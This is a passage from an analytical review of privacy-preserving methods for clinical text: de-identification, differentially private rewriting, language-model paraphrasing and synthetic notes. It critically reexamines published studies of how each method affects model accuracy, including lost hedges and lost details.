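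| Change to the training text | Smoking status | Obesity | Whether one sentence follows from another | Finding drug information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers become "XXXX" | +1.4 | +0.8 | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| All numbers become "XX" | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −5.1 |
| Synonyms replace words throughout | −8.3 | −9.0 | −8.4 | −9.7 |
| Four documents merged into one | −7.3 | −37.0 | −14.8 | Not tested |

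Removing identifiers made little difference, and the only statistically significant change was a small improvement on the sentence task. Hiding numbers mattered for drug information, which includes doses and strengths, but hardly at all for the other three tasks.

These results probably understate the harm from de-identification. The sentences in the third task came from MIMIC, the hospital collection that Liu and colleagues rephrased. Its names and real dates had already been taken out, so the software had few true identifiers left to remove. Also, none of the tasks would normally depend on where a patient lived or the time of year.

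In the Swedish study, Vakili and colleagues gave three copies of a general language model extra training, each on a different version of the hospital records: the originals, a version with realistic substitutes for the identifiers, and a version without the 13.65 percent of sentences that contained a marked identifier. They then trained each model on specific tasks. For diagnosis codes, the models scored 0.833, 0.832 and 0.833, in that order, compared with 0.799 for a model with no extra medical training. For judging how certain a doctor was about a diagnosis, they scored 0.732, 0.736 and 0.731, compared with 0.635.

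So the models learned medical Swedish about equally well from all three versions, including how doctors express uncertainty. But the researchers used unaltered notes in the second stage, when the models learned the tasks. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model can learn from altered cases how to make a decision.

Vakili and colleagues (2024) used substitutes in both stages. They trained 300 models on five tasks and concluded that the altered text was as useful as the original. They also describe two earlier experiments with much worse results, in which models trained on text with substitutes had to find identifiers in real notes. In one, the score fell from 0.862 to 0.728. In the other, the share of identifiers found fell from 85 to 50 percent, with places, hospital units and full dates affected most. These models had to learn what identifiers look like from the substitutes,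 and invented dates and place names may not resemble the ones doctors write.

### Placeholders or substitutes?

Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, using MIMIC, where placeholders make up about 6 percent of the text. They gave language models extra training on either the original placeholders or realistic substitutes, then taught each model to find identifiers in a separate set of records. RoBERTa large scored slightly higher with placeholders (98.4 compared with 98.2 on a 100-point scale), while XLM-RoBERTa large, a multilingual model, scored slightly higher with substitutes (98.0 compared with 97.7).

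The differences are too small to settle the choice, and finding identifiers is an unusual task. The test also couldn't detect whether these substitutes distorted medical facts. The program replaced dates with random ones between 2010 and 2022, so two visits a week apart could end up years apart. It replaced ages with random numbers from 1 to 110. Safe Harbor requires hospitals to hide only ages over 89, so many of the patients with hidden ages were probably very old, and the program could have given them children's ages.

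Training and test text should at least use the same method of replacing identifiers. In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019), a model trained on MIMIC text with placeholders showed no improvement at finding identifiers in records that contained realistic substitutes. The researchers suspected the mismatch was the cause. A model used in a hospital will process real names, which look much more like realistic substitutes than placeholders.

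Outside medicine, how much performance drops also depends on the task. Yermilov, Raheja and Chernodub (2023), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data*, trained one model to summarize news and another to judge whether film reviews were positive. The news model scored 42.8 for overlap with reference summaries when trained on the original text. With one of their detectors, it scored 41.9 when trained on text with substitutes and 41.6 with placeholders. When language models chose the substitutes, the score fell to 38.6. The film-review scores stayed within one point of the original throughout, presumably because whether a review is positive rarely depends on the names in it.

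### Where the identifier is evidence

Travel history partly survives Safe Harbor. A hospital can keep "Arizona" but not "Tucson", and for a patient in Boston, "Arizona" is enough to make a doctor consider valley fever. Losing the date of the trip is a bigger problem, because a trip two weeks ago is much stronger evidence than one ten months ago. The timing survives if the doctor wrote "back from Arizona two weeks ago", but not if the doctor wrote calendar dates, as in "Arizona 8/20 to 8/27".

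Exact age can matter among the very old. A 90-year-old has roughly twice the remaining life expectancy of a 100-year-old, so an operation whose benefits take three years to appear might be reasonable only for the younger patient. The shared record lists both patients as "90 or older". If their doctors made different decisions because of age, the model's training data would contain opposite answers for the same recorded age.

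Calendar years affect how developers test a model, even when they are irrelevant to treatment. MIMIC-III, an older release of the collection, shifts each patient's dates by a different amount, into the years 2100 to 2200. This preserves the intervals within each patient's record but hides which patients came first. Researchers therefore divided patients into training and test groups at random, whereas a hospital can only train a model on past patients and use it on future ones.

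Nestor, McDermott and colleagues got permission to see the true years of the records for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019). They used vital signs and laboratory results, not the text of notes, from the first day of 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict which patients would die there. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one common kind of model scored 0.82 when they split the stays at random into training and test sets. When they trained it on earlier years and tested it on each following year, it averaged 0.76, and its score in the worst year was 0.29 lower than in the first.

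The hospital had changed its record system in 2008. The item number for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045. With a random split, the model trained on records from both systems, so the change didn't affect it much. When the data was split by year, the model was tested on item numbers that weren't in its training data. Nestor and colleagues fixed most of the problem by having experts group items that meant the same thing, which reduced the largest drop to 0.06. Without the true years, they couldn't have measured the problem or shown that the solution worked.

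Safe Harbor would have allowed MIMIC to keep the year. A hospital could publish the true year of admission alongside the shifted dates, and developers could then test models on later patients. But an attacker would then know each patient's shift to within a year.

### What stays in the text

Deleting a word doesn't remove a fact that the rest of the note implies. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted every explicit mention of race, which isn't one of Safe Harbor's 18 identifiers, from nursing notes at two hospitals. They then trained models to tell which patients had described themselves as Black and which as White. The best models scored 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other, on the same scale where 0.5 is guessing.

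Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma for Black patients, and "reddened", "pale" and "bruising" for White patients. Adam and colleagues point out that nurses should record bruising in everyone, so they may have been missing it on darker skin. When the researchers removed the 25 most revealing words for each group, the score at the first hospital fell only to 0.73. Deleting "bruising" would also remove a symptom that doctors need to know about.

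When 42 physicians guessed the race of ten patients from their notes, they were right 54 percent of the time. A model would have scored about 50 percent on the same notes, because Adam and colleagues deliberately chose four that it classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about. The physicians' score is therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that models can detect something doctors can't. The physicians also said that about three-quarters of their answers were complete guesses, which is better evidence that the clues are hard for people to notice.

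To test whether this could affect treatment, the researchers made up treatment decisions for real patients and biased them against Black patients. A model trained on these decisions and on notes without explicit mentions of race partly reproduced the bias. When equally eligible Black patients were 30 percentage points less likely to get the treatment in the training data, the model was nearly 10 points less likely to recommend it for them. A hospital that deletes race from its notes might assume it has prevented this bias, but the deletion would also make the bias harder to check for.

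Whole notes are also easy to recognize. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues altered 3,500 MIMIC notes and used a simple word-matching program to find the original of each. It succeeded every time after de-identification, and even after synonyms had replaced words throughout. Only merging documents reduced its success, to 28 percent when four were combined, but merging also harmed the obesity model most. The test assumes that the attacker already has the original notes, so it better represents an attack by a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen database than one by an outsider without the notes.

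An attacker may not even need access to the training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a copy of a patient's note uses a model's responses to work out whether that note was in its training set. In *De-identification is not always enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) attacked a model trained on 8,066 de-identified hospital summaries to assign diagnosis codes. The attack flagged notes as training data, and the share it flagged was 47 percentage points higher for actual training notes than for other notes.

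De-identification can't prevent this, because the attack depends on how training on the whole note affected the model, and the name is a tiny part of the note. Training on half as many notes, each cut by more than half, lowered the attack's advantage to 36 points, but it also lowered the model's score from 0.71 to 0.64. Sarkar and colleagues found similar privacy problems with generated notes that were almost as useful as real ones. The attack reveals only that someone was in the training set, which would be harmless for a general hospital model but serious if every patient in the set had HIV.

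### Rewriting with a mathematical limit

Differential privacy replaces the list of identifiers with a mathematical limit on what the new text can reveal. A rewriting program chooses its words partly at random, so a reader can't be sure what the original said. Any wording can be at most e^ε times as likely with one original as with another, where ε is a number called the privacy budget. A smaller budget means more randomness and more privacy.

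Arnold (2026), in *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, tested two such programs on 9,691 web documents and counted 67 grammatical features before and after. Both programs reduced expressions of time and place, personal pronouns and direct questions. One program, which paraphrased sentences using the older language model GPT-2, also used fewer clauses with "because" and "although", but about two and a half times as many connectives such as "since" and "whereas". The other program, which replaced words in context, changed less overall and used more "because" clauses than the original writers.

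Losing words for time and place would be a serious problem for the valley fever note, which depends on both. But Arnold didn't test medical notes, and counting features can't show whether a rewritten text lost a harmless "yesterday" or the only mention of Arizona. Arnold concludes that the programs preserve the content of a text while changing its style. That may be true of the general topic, but the content of a medical case includes details like "two weeks after returning from Arizona".

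The formal guarantee was also weak at these settings. The strictest budget was 10, which allows a choice of words to be about 22,000 times as likely with one original as with another. The actual leak may be much smaller, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that. A program can also fail to meet the guarantee it claims. Igamberdiev, Arnold and Habernal (2022), in *DP-Rewrite*, found a privacy leak in the way one differentially private system had prepared its model.

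### Deciding what to keep

For most medical decisions, removing names, phone numbers and street addresses is clearly worthwhile. It keeps anyone who opens the file from immediately seeing whose record it is, and the studies of trained models found little loss in performance. Removing places and dates adds some protection, but a hospital should first ask what developers will use the notes for.

Expert Determination allows a hospital to release different versions of the same data. HHS gives the example of an expert who prepares two versions, one with detailed locations and five-year age groups, the other with broad locations and exact ages. The expert can approve both only if nobody could combine them. Preventing this may be possible with tables, but it is much harder with notes, because a program that can match an altered note to its original could probably match two altered versions to each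 other. A hospital could avoid this problem by putting different patients in each version.

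## Rephrasing real cases with a language model

A language model that rephrases a note can change every sentence, whereas de-identification leaves most of the wording alone. Liu and colleagues rephrased their 4.6 million MIMIC notes with versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen that have 7 or 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Models that small can run on a hospital's own computers, so the notes don't have to leave the hospital. Each model rephrased the collection twice, once with each note whole and once with the notes split into pieces of about 150 words.

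Liu and colleagues then trained classifiers, programs that assign labels to a text, on the original notes and on each rephrased version. For two of the four tasks, the classifier read what staff had written by the end of the patient's first day in intensive care. It had to predict whether the patient would die in the hospital and which of 369 payment groups, used for billing, the stay would fall into. For the other two tasks, it read only the discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of a stay, and had to predict whether the patient would be back within 30 days and which of 7,942 diagnosis codes applied.

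A classifier can get some of a patient's codes right and miss others, so Liu and colleagues scored the coding task with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of assigned codes that are correct, and recall is the share of correct codes that the classifier assigned.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 out of 100. The scores for death and readmission run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction.

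| Notes used for training and testing | Death in hospital | Readmission | Payment group (% correct) | Diagnosis codes (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.87 | 0.63 | 31.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama, whole notes | 0.87 | 0.60 | 30.6 | 45.8 |
| Mistral, whole notes | 0.88 | 0.64 | 31.5 | 52.2 |
| Qwen, whole notes | 0.86 | 0.56 | 29.9 | 45.2 |
| Llama, in pieces | 0.87 | 0.65 | 30.5 | 53.9 |
| Mistral, in pieces | 0.88 | 0.64 | 30.9 | 54.9 |
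| Qwen, in pieces | 0.87 | 0.62 | 29.3 | 51.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that rephrasing preserved the key information for the first three tasks. The evidence is good for predicting death, where no version did noticeably worse than the originals. It is weaker for readmission, which was hard to predict even from the originals. The originals scored 0.63, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.69, and Qwen's whole-note version scored 0.56. If that drop is real, the classifier lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the experiment wasn't precise enough to rule that out. For payment groups, Qwen's two versions scored slightly but clearly below the originals, since the confidence intervals don't overlap.

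Diagnosis coding got worse with every model. Rephrasing whole notes lowered the classifiers' scores by between 7 and 20 percent from the original 56.4. Liu and colleagues report this loss as 4 to 10 percent, but their figures are points on a 100-point scale.

This is probably because many facts in a record indicate a high risk of death, so a classifier can miss several and still get the answer right. A diagnosis code, however, may depend on a single mention. For example, a discharge summary may mention a patient's pacemaker only once, and medical devices were among the types of term that the rephrased notes most often left out.

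Each classifier was tested on the same version of the notes it was trained on, so the drop in coding scores is good evidence that rephrasing removed details. The scores don't show, however, how well a classifier trained on rephrased notes would do on real ones.

### Whole notes or pieces

Rephrasing the text in pieces recovered most of the lost coding performance. With Llama, the gap to the originals shrank from 10.6 points to 2.5. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small models having difficulty keeping track of a long text.

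Their claim-by-claim fact-check, which used Google's Gemini 2.5, supports that explanation. Five of the 25 notes they checked were discharge summaries of more than 2,000 words, and the table shows the results for those five.

| Model and method | Claims per rephrased note | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, whole notes | 101 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Llama, in pieces | 297 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Mistral, whole notes | 186 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
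| Mistral, in pieces | 251 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

When Llama rephrased a long note whole, the result supported less than a third of the original's claims. Rephrasing it in pieces raised that share to 79 percent, while precision fell by less than 4 points. But the rephrased notes also became much longer, so the number of false or unsupported claims per note roughly quadrupled, from about 10 of 101 to about 39 of 297. With Mistral, the number roughly doubled, from 8 to 16.

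Many of the extra errors arise because the model is given only part of the note. Suppose the first page of a note names an antibiotic and the second reads only "no better on it". A model given only the second page may fill in the name of a common antibiotic, which may be the wrong one.

For a coding classifier, the extra facts evidently helped more than the extra errors hurt. A doctor reading one patient's note might prefer the shorter version, which leaves out more but contains fewer false statements. Five notes are too few to estimate the size of the trade-off precisely, and it varied greatly between models. Mistral gained only 6 points of recall from rewriting notes in pieces, because it had left out much less to begin with.

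Larger models might do better with long notes. Liu and colleagues also tried Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, and the larger Mixtral, giving both the notes in pieces. The models' coding scores were 53.7 and 54.8, about the same as Llama's and Mistral's. None of these models is close to the best of 2026, so the results reflect what a hospital can run cheaply more than what language models can do.

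### Mistakes in fluent prose

A member of the team with a background in medical informatics sorted a sample of the unsupported claims. The most common problem was misreading the context. In one note, physical therapy had cleared the patient to leave for rehabilitation, but the rephrased version credited occupational therapy. In another, a follow-up appointment with the patient's primary care doctor became one with a gastroenterologist.

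Other errors confused times or numbers. A current smoker became a former smoker, and an early pulse reading became the most recent one. A breathing rate of 18 and an oxygen saturation of 96 became a blood pressure of "18/97", which no conscious patient could have. Some claims had almost no support, such as that doctors had treated a patient's anemia with iron, when the note mentioned only a test of how the blood carries iron.

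How much they matter depends on the decision. It rarely matters which therapist cleared a patient, but whether the patient smokes matters a great deal when an X-ray "cannot exclude mass", as in the Bakersfield note.

One of the listed errors probably began with de-identification. The rephrased note said that the patient had one or two drinks a day, where the original had "4-20" inside the double brackets that MIMIC uses for replaced identifiers. The doctor had probably written a range such as "1-2", which the de-identification software mistook for a date and replaced with another. Liu and colleagues turned such markers into blanks before rephrasing, so the model most likely received no number and filled the gap with a plausible one. The guess may have been correct, but a reader of the rephrased note would have no sign that it was a guess.

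### Rephrasing again, and adding to the originals

A note may be rewritten more than once, for example when a hospital tidies its records and a developer later paraphrases them. To imitate this, Liu and colleagues had a model rephrase its own output over five rounds. Coding scores fell gradually, in some cases by a large margin, but didn't collapse. Readmission scores stayed about level, but they were too imprecise to rule out a moderate decline.

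The gradual decline makes sense, because in each round the model was given only the text from the round before. Once it had left out any mention of a pacemaker, it could restore that detail only by guessing. The model itself stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when developers retrain a model on its own output.

Rephrased notes were more useful when added to the originals. Liu and colleagues trained one coding classifier on real notes and another on the same notes plus Mistral's piece-by-piece rephrasings of them. They tested both on real notes. Across all codes, F1 rose only from 56.4 to 57.0. For the 391 rarest codes, which each appeared ten times in the whole dataset, it rose from 3.6 to 10.4.

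A score of 10.4 is still very low, and a person would have to check any rare codes the classifier assigned. But the gain is interesting because the rephrasing model knew nothing about the codes. About seven of a rare code's ten notes would have been in the training set, and the second version gave the classifier another seven examples in different words. That may have helped it distinguish the disease from one doctor's way of describing it.

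The added notes also gave the classifier more text to train on. Liu and colleagues don't report a third classifier trained on two identical copies of each real note, which would have shown whether the new wording mattered or only the repetition.

### "Possible" becomes "is"

None of the four prediction tasks directly measured whether rephrasing kept the doctor's doubts. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) built a benchmark for this from 1,200 hospital documents, including sections of discharge summaries and radiology reports. A program searched the documents for phrases that show how sure the writer was and paired each phrase with the condition it described. This gave 9,184 pairs at five levels of certainty. "No pneumonia" belongs to the most certain level, followed by "likely", "possible" and "unclear". In the last level, the writer only names something to check for, as in "rule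 out pneumonia".

Three models from 2025 (GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then summarized each document for the next doctor and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. None of them was its maker's strongest model.

With ordinary instructions, the models mentioned only 33 to 55 percent of the conditions. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a summary has to leave things out. When they did mention a condition, they kept the original level of certainty only 34 to 46 percent of the time. Another 38 to 45 percent of the time, they dropped the phrase expressing uncertainty and stated the condition as fact. They made a statement more doubtful than the original about 2 percent of the time or less.

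The exact percentages depend on a fixed list of phrases, which as published includes "may be" and "may represent" but not "may have". If the scoring program recognized only the listed phrases, it would count "you may have pneumonia", a faithful translation of "possible pneumonia" for a patient, as a definite diagnosis. It could do the same with "you do not have pneumonia", because the list includes "no" and "absent" but not "do not have". This matters a lot because 35 percent of the pairs are plain negations like "no pneumonia". These errors could partly explain why the versions for patients scored worse than the summaries for doctors.

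The results show other signs of noise. The list puts "possible" under two different levels. Two team members with medical backgrounds checked 891 pairs and judged 82 percent correct. The reported outcomes add up to only 84 to 93 percent of the conditions the models kept, and the rest are not accounted for. Models probably do tend to remove doubt, because this appeared with every model and in both tasks, but the claim that they preserve it less than half the time is less certain.

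Du and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, telling the models to add nothing, stay close to the original's meaning and detail, and not turn hedged statements into definite ones. The share of conditions that kept their original level of certainty rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, reaching at most 63 percent for the summaries and 48 percent for the patients' versions. The models also mentioned more of the conditions under this prompt, so some of the gain may have come from staying closer to the text in general.

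Language models seem able to recognize doubt even when they remove it in rephrasing. When Gemini was given a short passage and asked directly how certain the writer was, it chose the correct level out of five 78 percent of the time. It had the most trouble with "possible", which it confused with neighboring levels.

Claude's ordinary summaries kept the level of certainty for 43 percent of the conditions they mentioned, and its stricter ones did so for 63 percent. Their scores on BERTScore, the similarity measure, were 83 and 86, so a developer who relied on it would hardly have noticed the problem.

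### Shorter and longer radiology reports

In *The Slop Paradox*, Ansari (2026) studied rewriting for both patient care and training data. Ansari prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite 450 chest X-ray reports in three ways: as a summary for the patient's record, as a standardized report "suitable for training a clinical NLP system" (software that processes medical text), and as a clean teaching example that could go into a training dataset.

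| | Summary | Standardized report | Teaching example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length compared with the original | 0.7 times | 4.6 times | 3.7 times |
| Medical terms lost | 51% | 27% | 29% |
| Hedges lost | 44% | 32% | 26% |
| Similarity to the X-ray image (original: 0.361) | 0.336 | 0.196 | 0.212 |

The two longer versions still lost more than a quarter of the original terms, so length is not a reliable sign of completeness. Ansari attributes the extra length to formatting and explanation. The original reports averaged only 41 words, so they contained little to explain.

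A term counted as kept only if the same string, or part of it, appeared in the new version. Ansari describes this as a cautious measure because partial matches count. But it overstates loss when a rewriter uses synonyms, such as changing "enlarged heart" to "cardiomegaly", which preserves the meaning. The true loss of medical content could therefore be smaller than the table suggests, especially for the standardized reports, where the prompt encouraged such changes.

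The hedging figures are averages over the 94 reports that contained any hedges. For both longer versions, the median loss was zero, so at least half of the reports lost no hedges by this count, while others lost most or all of them. This unevenness may be worse for training than an even loss, because equally doubtful findings would be hedged in some reports and stated flatly in others.

*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) converts radiologists' hedging phrases into probabilities. Ansari cites an average of 0.46 for findings stated tentatively, which is close to the 40 percent in the invented effusion example. If the estimate is right, a rewriter who states such findings as facts will be wrong more than half the time.

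Counting hedges can also mislead. Ansari's program counted words such as "suspicious" and "subtle" wherever they occurred, so "no suspicious nodules" would count as a hedge although it expresses little doubt. Reports without significant findings lost the largest share of their hedges in the summaries, 67 percent, but only 11 of these reports contained a hedge. Ansari suggests that phrases like "no definite pneumothorax" disappeared when the model condensed a report to "normal chest X-ray". That may well happen, but the program didn't search for "no definite", so the loss of such phrases can't explain the figure.

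Du and colleagues tested the same Gemini model and found that its ordinary summaries kept the right level of certainty for 46 percent of the conditions they mentioned. Ansari's summaries kept 56 percent of hedges. The two figures measure different things. Du and colleagues checked each condition separately, while Ansari counted hedges anywhere in the text, so a new "possible" added to one finding could offset one lost from another.

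### Does tidying pull a report away from its image?

Ansari's main claim concerns the last row of the table, which compares how well the reports match their X-rays. The scores come from BiomedCLIP, a medical model trained on images paired with text. The summaries lost the most terms but matched the images almost as well as the originals did, while the two versions meant for training data matched much worse. Ansari gives the drops as 2.5, 16.5 and 14.9 percent, but these are differences on the similarity scale. Relative to the original score, the drops are 7, 46 and 41 percent. The "slop paradox" of the title is that making a report look cleaner for training makes it match its image less well.

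Truncation is a simpler possible explanation. BiomedCLIP accepts a limited amount of text, so Ansari kept only the first 1,000 characters of each report. A 41-word report fits within that limit, but a version 4.6 times as long has about 190 words, which usually takes more than 1,000 characters. If the longer version opens with headings and a description of the technique and puts its conclusion last, as radiology reports usually do, the cut can remove the sentences that describe the disease, and BiomedCLIP would then be comparing the X-ray mostly with boilerplate.

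Ansari acknowledges the problem but argues that it can't explain the drop for the teaching examples, which were shorter than the standardized reports. However, Ansari reports that the teaching examples exceeded the limit too, so cutting the text could have lowered both scores.

Even without the cut, added headings could lower the score because they describe nothing visible in the image. Adding the same headings to the original reports would show how much of the drop they cause. Scoring only the sentences about findings would show whether the model had changed the report's description of the patient.

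It is also unclear what a lower score would mean for training. The summaries lost half of the medical terms while their similarity to the image barely changed, so the score evidently misses much of what a doctor would want to know. Ansari didn't train a model on any of the versions and says such experiments are still needed. The results are a good reason to check standardized reports before using them, but they don't establish a paradox, because the study used only one rewriting model and one rewrite of each report for each prompt.

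Ansari had also expected rewriting to damage reports on rare conditions most, but none of nine comparisons between rare and common conditions showed a reliable difference, and most leaned toward more damage for common ones. If rewriting harms all conditions equally, a developer who compared a model's performance on each condition with a baseline from the original reports would see it decline on all of them. So it doesn't follow that monitoring performance on particular conditions wouldn't reveal the problem, as the paper concludes.

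### A study that found no loss

Hier, Carrithers and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Standardizing Physician Notes Improves Accuracy of Clinical Concept Extraction Without Information Loss*. A journal later published it as *Preprocessing of Physician Notes by LLMs Improves Clinical Concept Extraction*. GPT-4o edited 1,618 notes from a neurology clinic, mostly about patients with multiple sclerosis. On average, it expanded 13 abbreviations per note, corrected 5 grammatical errors and 3 misspellings, and replaced 3 informal expressions with standard terms. It also sorted each note under fixed headings.

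A simple program then searched the notes for signs and symptoms from a standard list, the Human Phenotype Ontology. Its F1 was 0.40 on the raw notes and 0.61 on the edited notes. Recall rose from 0.61 to 0.68. These figures imply that precision rose much more, from about 0.30 to 0.55, so most of the improvement came from fewer wrong matches.

People also compared 100 of the edited notes with the originals and found no invented content or significant omissions. If they caught every problem, probably fewer than about 3 percent of the edited notes have one. That is much better than anything Liu and colleagues or Ansari found.

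Part of the difference comes from what the models were asked to do. Hier and colleagues gave a list of specific corrections to a much stronger model than Llama 8B. Liu and colleagues asked small models for "a diverse paraphrase", and Ansari's first prompt asked for a summary. A model that expands "BP" to "blood pressure" has fewer chances to drop a fact than one that rewrites the whole paragraph. It can still introduce errors, because "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mental status, and a model that spells it out has to choose one.

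Much of the remaining difference comes from how the rewrites are scored. Hier and colleagues give the example of replacing "upgoing toe" with "Babinski sign", the standard name for the same abnormal reflex. Their program looks for exact phrases from its list, so it finds the symptom only after the change. Ansari's count would treat the same change as a lost term, because the original words are gone. The same edit could therefore raise one score and lower the other without changing the patient information in the note.

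The original notes may have contained the information in words the program couldn't match. Liu and colleagues' classifiers depended less on exact wording, because they trained on notes full of abbreviations and could learn what the abbreviations meant. They therefore gained less from tidier prose, and the effect of the missing details was visible.

The search program also can't detect when a rewrite makes a diagnosis sound more certain. It checks whether a note denies a symptom, but it treats "possible optic neuritis" and "optic neuritis" alike, so GPT-4o could have deleted every "possible" without lowering the score. The human reviewers might have noticed, but the paper doesn't report a separate check of hedging.

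The answer key is another weakness. GPT-4 picked out the phrases that counted as correct, and the search program converted them to standard terms. GPT-4o, a model from the same family, edited the notes, so the notes and the key could easily agree in wording. Even after editing, the program missed about a third of the terms in the key (recall was 0.68). The scores can't show whether the edited notes omitted these terms or only worded them differently, although Hier and colleagues take the joint rise in precision and recall as a sign that GPT-4o left out nothing relevant.

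This is still a good reason for a hospital to lightly edit its records if it wants to search them for symptoms, provided it keeps the originals. Justifying training a model on the edited notes instead would need a different test, with an answer key made by people and decisions that depend on timing and doubt.

### Notes that sound alike

Rewriting can also remove differences between writers. In *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* (Arihisa, Nishiyama and colleagues, 2026), 35 psychiatrists and 24 internists wrote notes on the same two invented patients, one with depression and one with schizophrenia. Four language models also wrote notes on these patients, once as a psychiatrist and once as an internist.

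The models' notes were longer and more repetitive than the doctors'. One internist recorded the patient's complaints simply as "hallucinations, delusions". Psychiatrists writing about schizophrenia favored specific words such as "auditory hallucination" and "risperidone", a drug for the condition, while the models favored general ones such as "family" and "symptoms". The psychiatrists and internists had recognizably different styles, but the models wrote in much the same way whichever role they had.

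Arihisa and colleagues had 118 notes from doctors and only a handful from models, so they treat the comparison as descriptive. They measured style, not accuracy, and a longer note may be more complete. They also invited everyone to fill in missing details, which favors writers who add plausible material. If rephrasing real notes has a similar effect, a model trained on the results would get little practice with records as short as the internist's. But the study can't show whether it does, because the models wrote their notes from a scenario that GPT-4o had helped draft, with no doctor's note to rephrase.

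## Cases that a language model makes up

Unlike a rephrased note, a case made up by a language model usually has no original to compare it with, so nobody can count what the text left out. Taken together, made-up cases may not resemble the ones doctors see. How likely that is depends on where the facts in them come from.

In the simplest method, nearly all the facts come from the language model. The valley fever story with the dust storm could have been produced this way. *SynGP500* (Songsiritat, 2025) describes 500 Australian general-practice notes that GPT-5 wrote with much more guidance. The conditions came from the national training curriculum for family doctors, weighted by how often patients bring them to a clinic. Each note also had a setting, such as a remote outreach service, and an invented doctor with particular writing habits and a rate of typing errors. In one note, a patient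 with school sores calls them "cold sores" and treats them with an old, unidentified cream.

Guidance like this adds only the kinds of variety that the developer thinks to ask for. The language model still fills in everything else about the patient according to its own probabilities.

A second source is coded hospital data, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. Fatehi, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR*, had GPT-4.1 write notes for 1,485 visits by 100 patients. Automatic checkers compared each note with the codes and sent it back for up to two revisions, after which 91.4 percent passed. Applied to the Bakersfield patient, the method might produce this invented note:

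> 46-year-old woman, ZIP code area 933. Azithromycin prescribed six days ago. Temperature 38.4 °C, heart rate 104, oxygen saturation 95 percent. Chest X-ray performed. Diagnosis: pneumonia.

This note keeps the place and the six-day interval, although de-identification and the exam vignette lost one or both. But "legs and back ache" and "cannot exclude mass" probably never had a code, so the note can't include them unless the model guesses, which Fatehi and colleagues told it not to do. A physician who read some of the notes found them readable, but they mostly listed coded events and lacked the examination findings and reasoning of a real note.

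Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, moved a step further from individual people. They started with 62,901 real notes from an American agency that helps clients with housing. A model running on their own computers extracted facts from the notes, and they calculated how often needs, services and setbacks occurred together or followed one another. They used those statistics to generate histories for 87 made-up clients, which GPT-5.2 wrote up as 3,137 notes. This method can preserve only the patterns that someone thought to measure.

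The last option is to start from an existing document and replace the part that matters for the task. In *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction*, Gan, Barlow and colleagues (2026) removed identifying details from ten real letters from a London epilepsy clinic. GPT-5 then rewrote the letters thousands of times, each time with a different description of how often the patient had seizures. The generated letters keep the layout and tone of real letters, but draw on only ten of them. Published case reports can also serve as the starting point, but the generated cases then inherit the hindsight and rare diseases found in such reports, including those Wu and colleagues converted.

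### Results on real text

Few developers have used real text to test what models learn from made-up cases. Songsiritat, who didn't have ethics approval to use real notes, tested a program on 19 fictional ones. Just one project in Apartsin and Aperstein's survey has a score on real text, and it used generated cases only to supplement real ones.

The table covers three studies that trained models on generated cases and tested them on real ones. The third, *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (Challa, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), used made-up lung cancer records to teach a model to find a tumor's stage. Scores run from 0 to 1. The scores for seizures and tumors are accuracy. The score for clients' needs is macro-F1, which averages F1 over all categories so that rare needs count as much as common ones.

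| Task | Generated training cases | Score on real text | Score after training on real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure frequency, detailed labels | 15,000 letters | 0.79 (two models) | 0.74 and 0.76 (1,481 letters, simpler labels) |
| Seizure frequency, simple labels | 1,797 letters | 0.68 to 0.72 (seven models) | 0.74 to 0.80 (1,481 letters) |
| Client's main need, notes from sampled facts | 1,895 notes | 0.438 | 0.528 (30,216 notes) |
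| Client's main need, notes from a one-line prompt | 162 notes | 0.267 | 0.528 (30,216 notes) |
| Tumor stage, lung cancer | About 300 to 500 records | No better than always giving the most common stage | Not tested |
| Tumor size and local spread, mixed cancers | About 300 to 500 records | 0.59 to 0.62 (most common stage: 0.35) | Not tested |

The first row shows the best result for generated cases, and Gan and colleagues conclude that such cases can match or beat real ones. But the real and generated letters in that row also had different kinds of labels. The real letters were labelled only with the number of seizures per month, while the generated ones had labels such as "4 to 5 per month", along with an explanation and a supporting sentence. When both kinds of letter had simple labels, all seven models did worse with generated letters, averaging 0.70 compared with 0.77. Adding the detailed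 labels and explanations to a similar number of generated letters raised the average to 0.76.

So most of the improvement came from better labels, and real letters might have gained as much from them. One of the seven models also reached 0.80 after training on real letters with simple labels, higher than either model trained on 15,000 generated letters. Still, detailed labels are expensive to add to real letters and almost free with generated ones. The whole generated set cost about £300. For a hospital that can't get real letters from elsewhere, a score of 0.79 at that price is a very good result.

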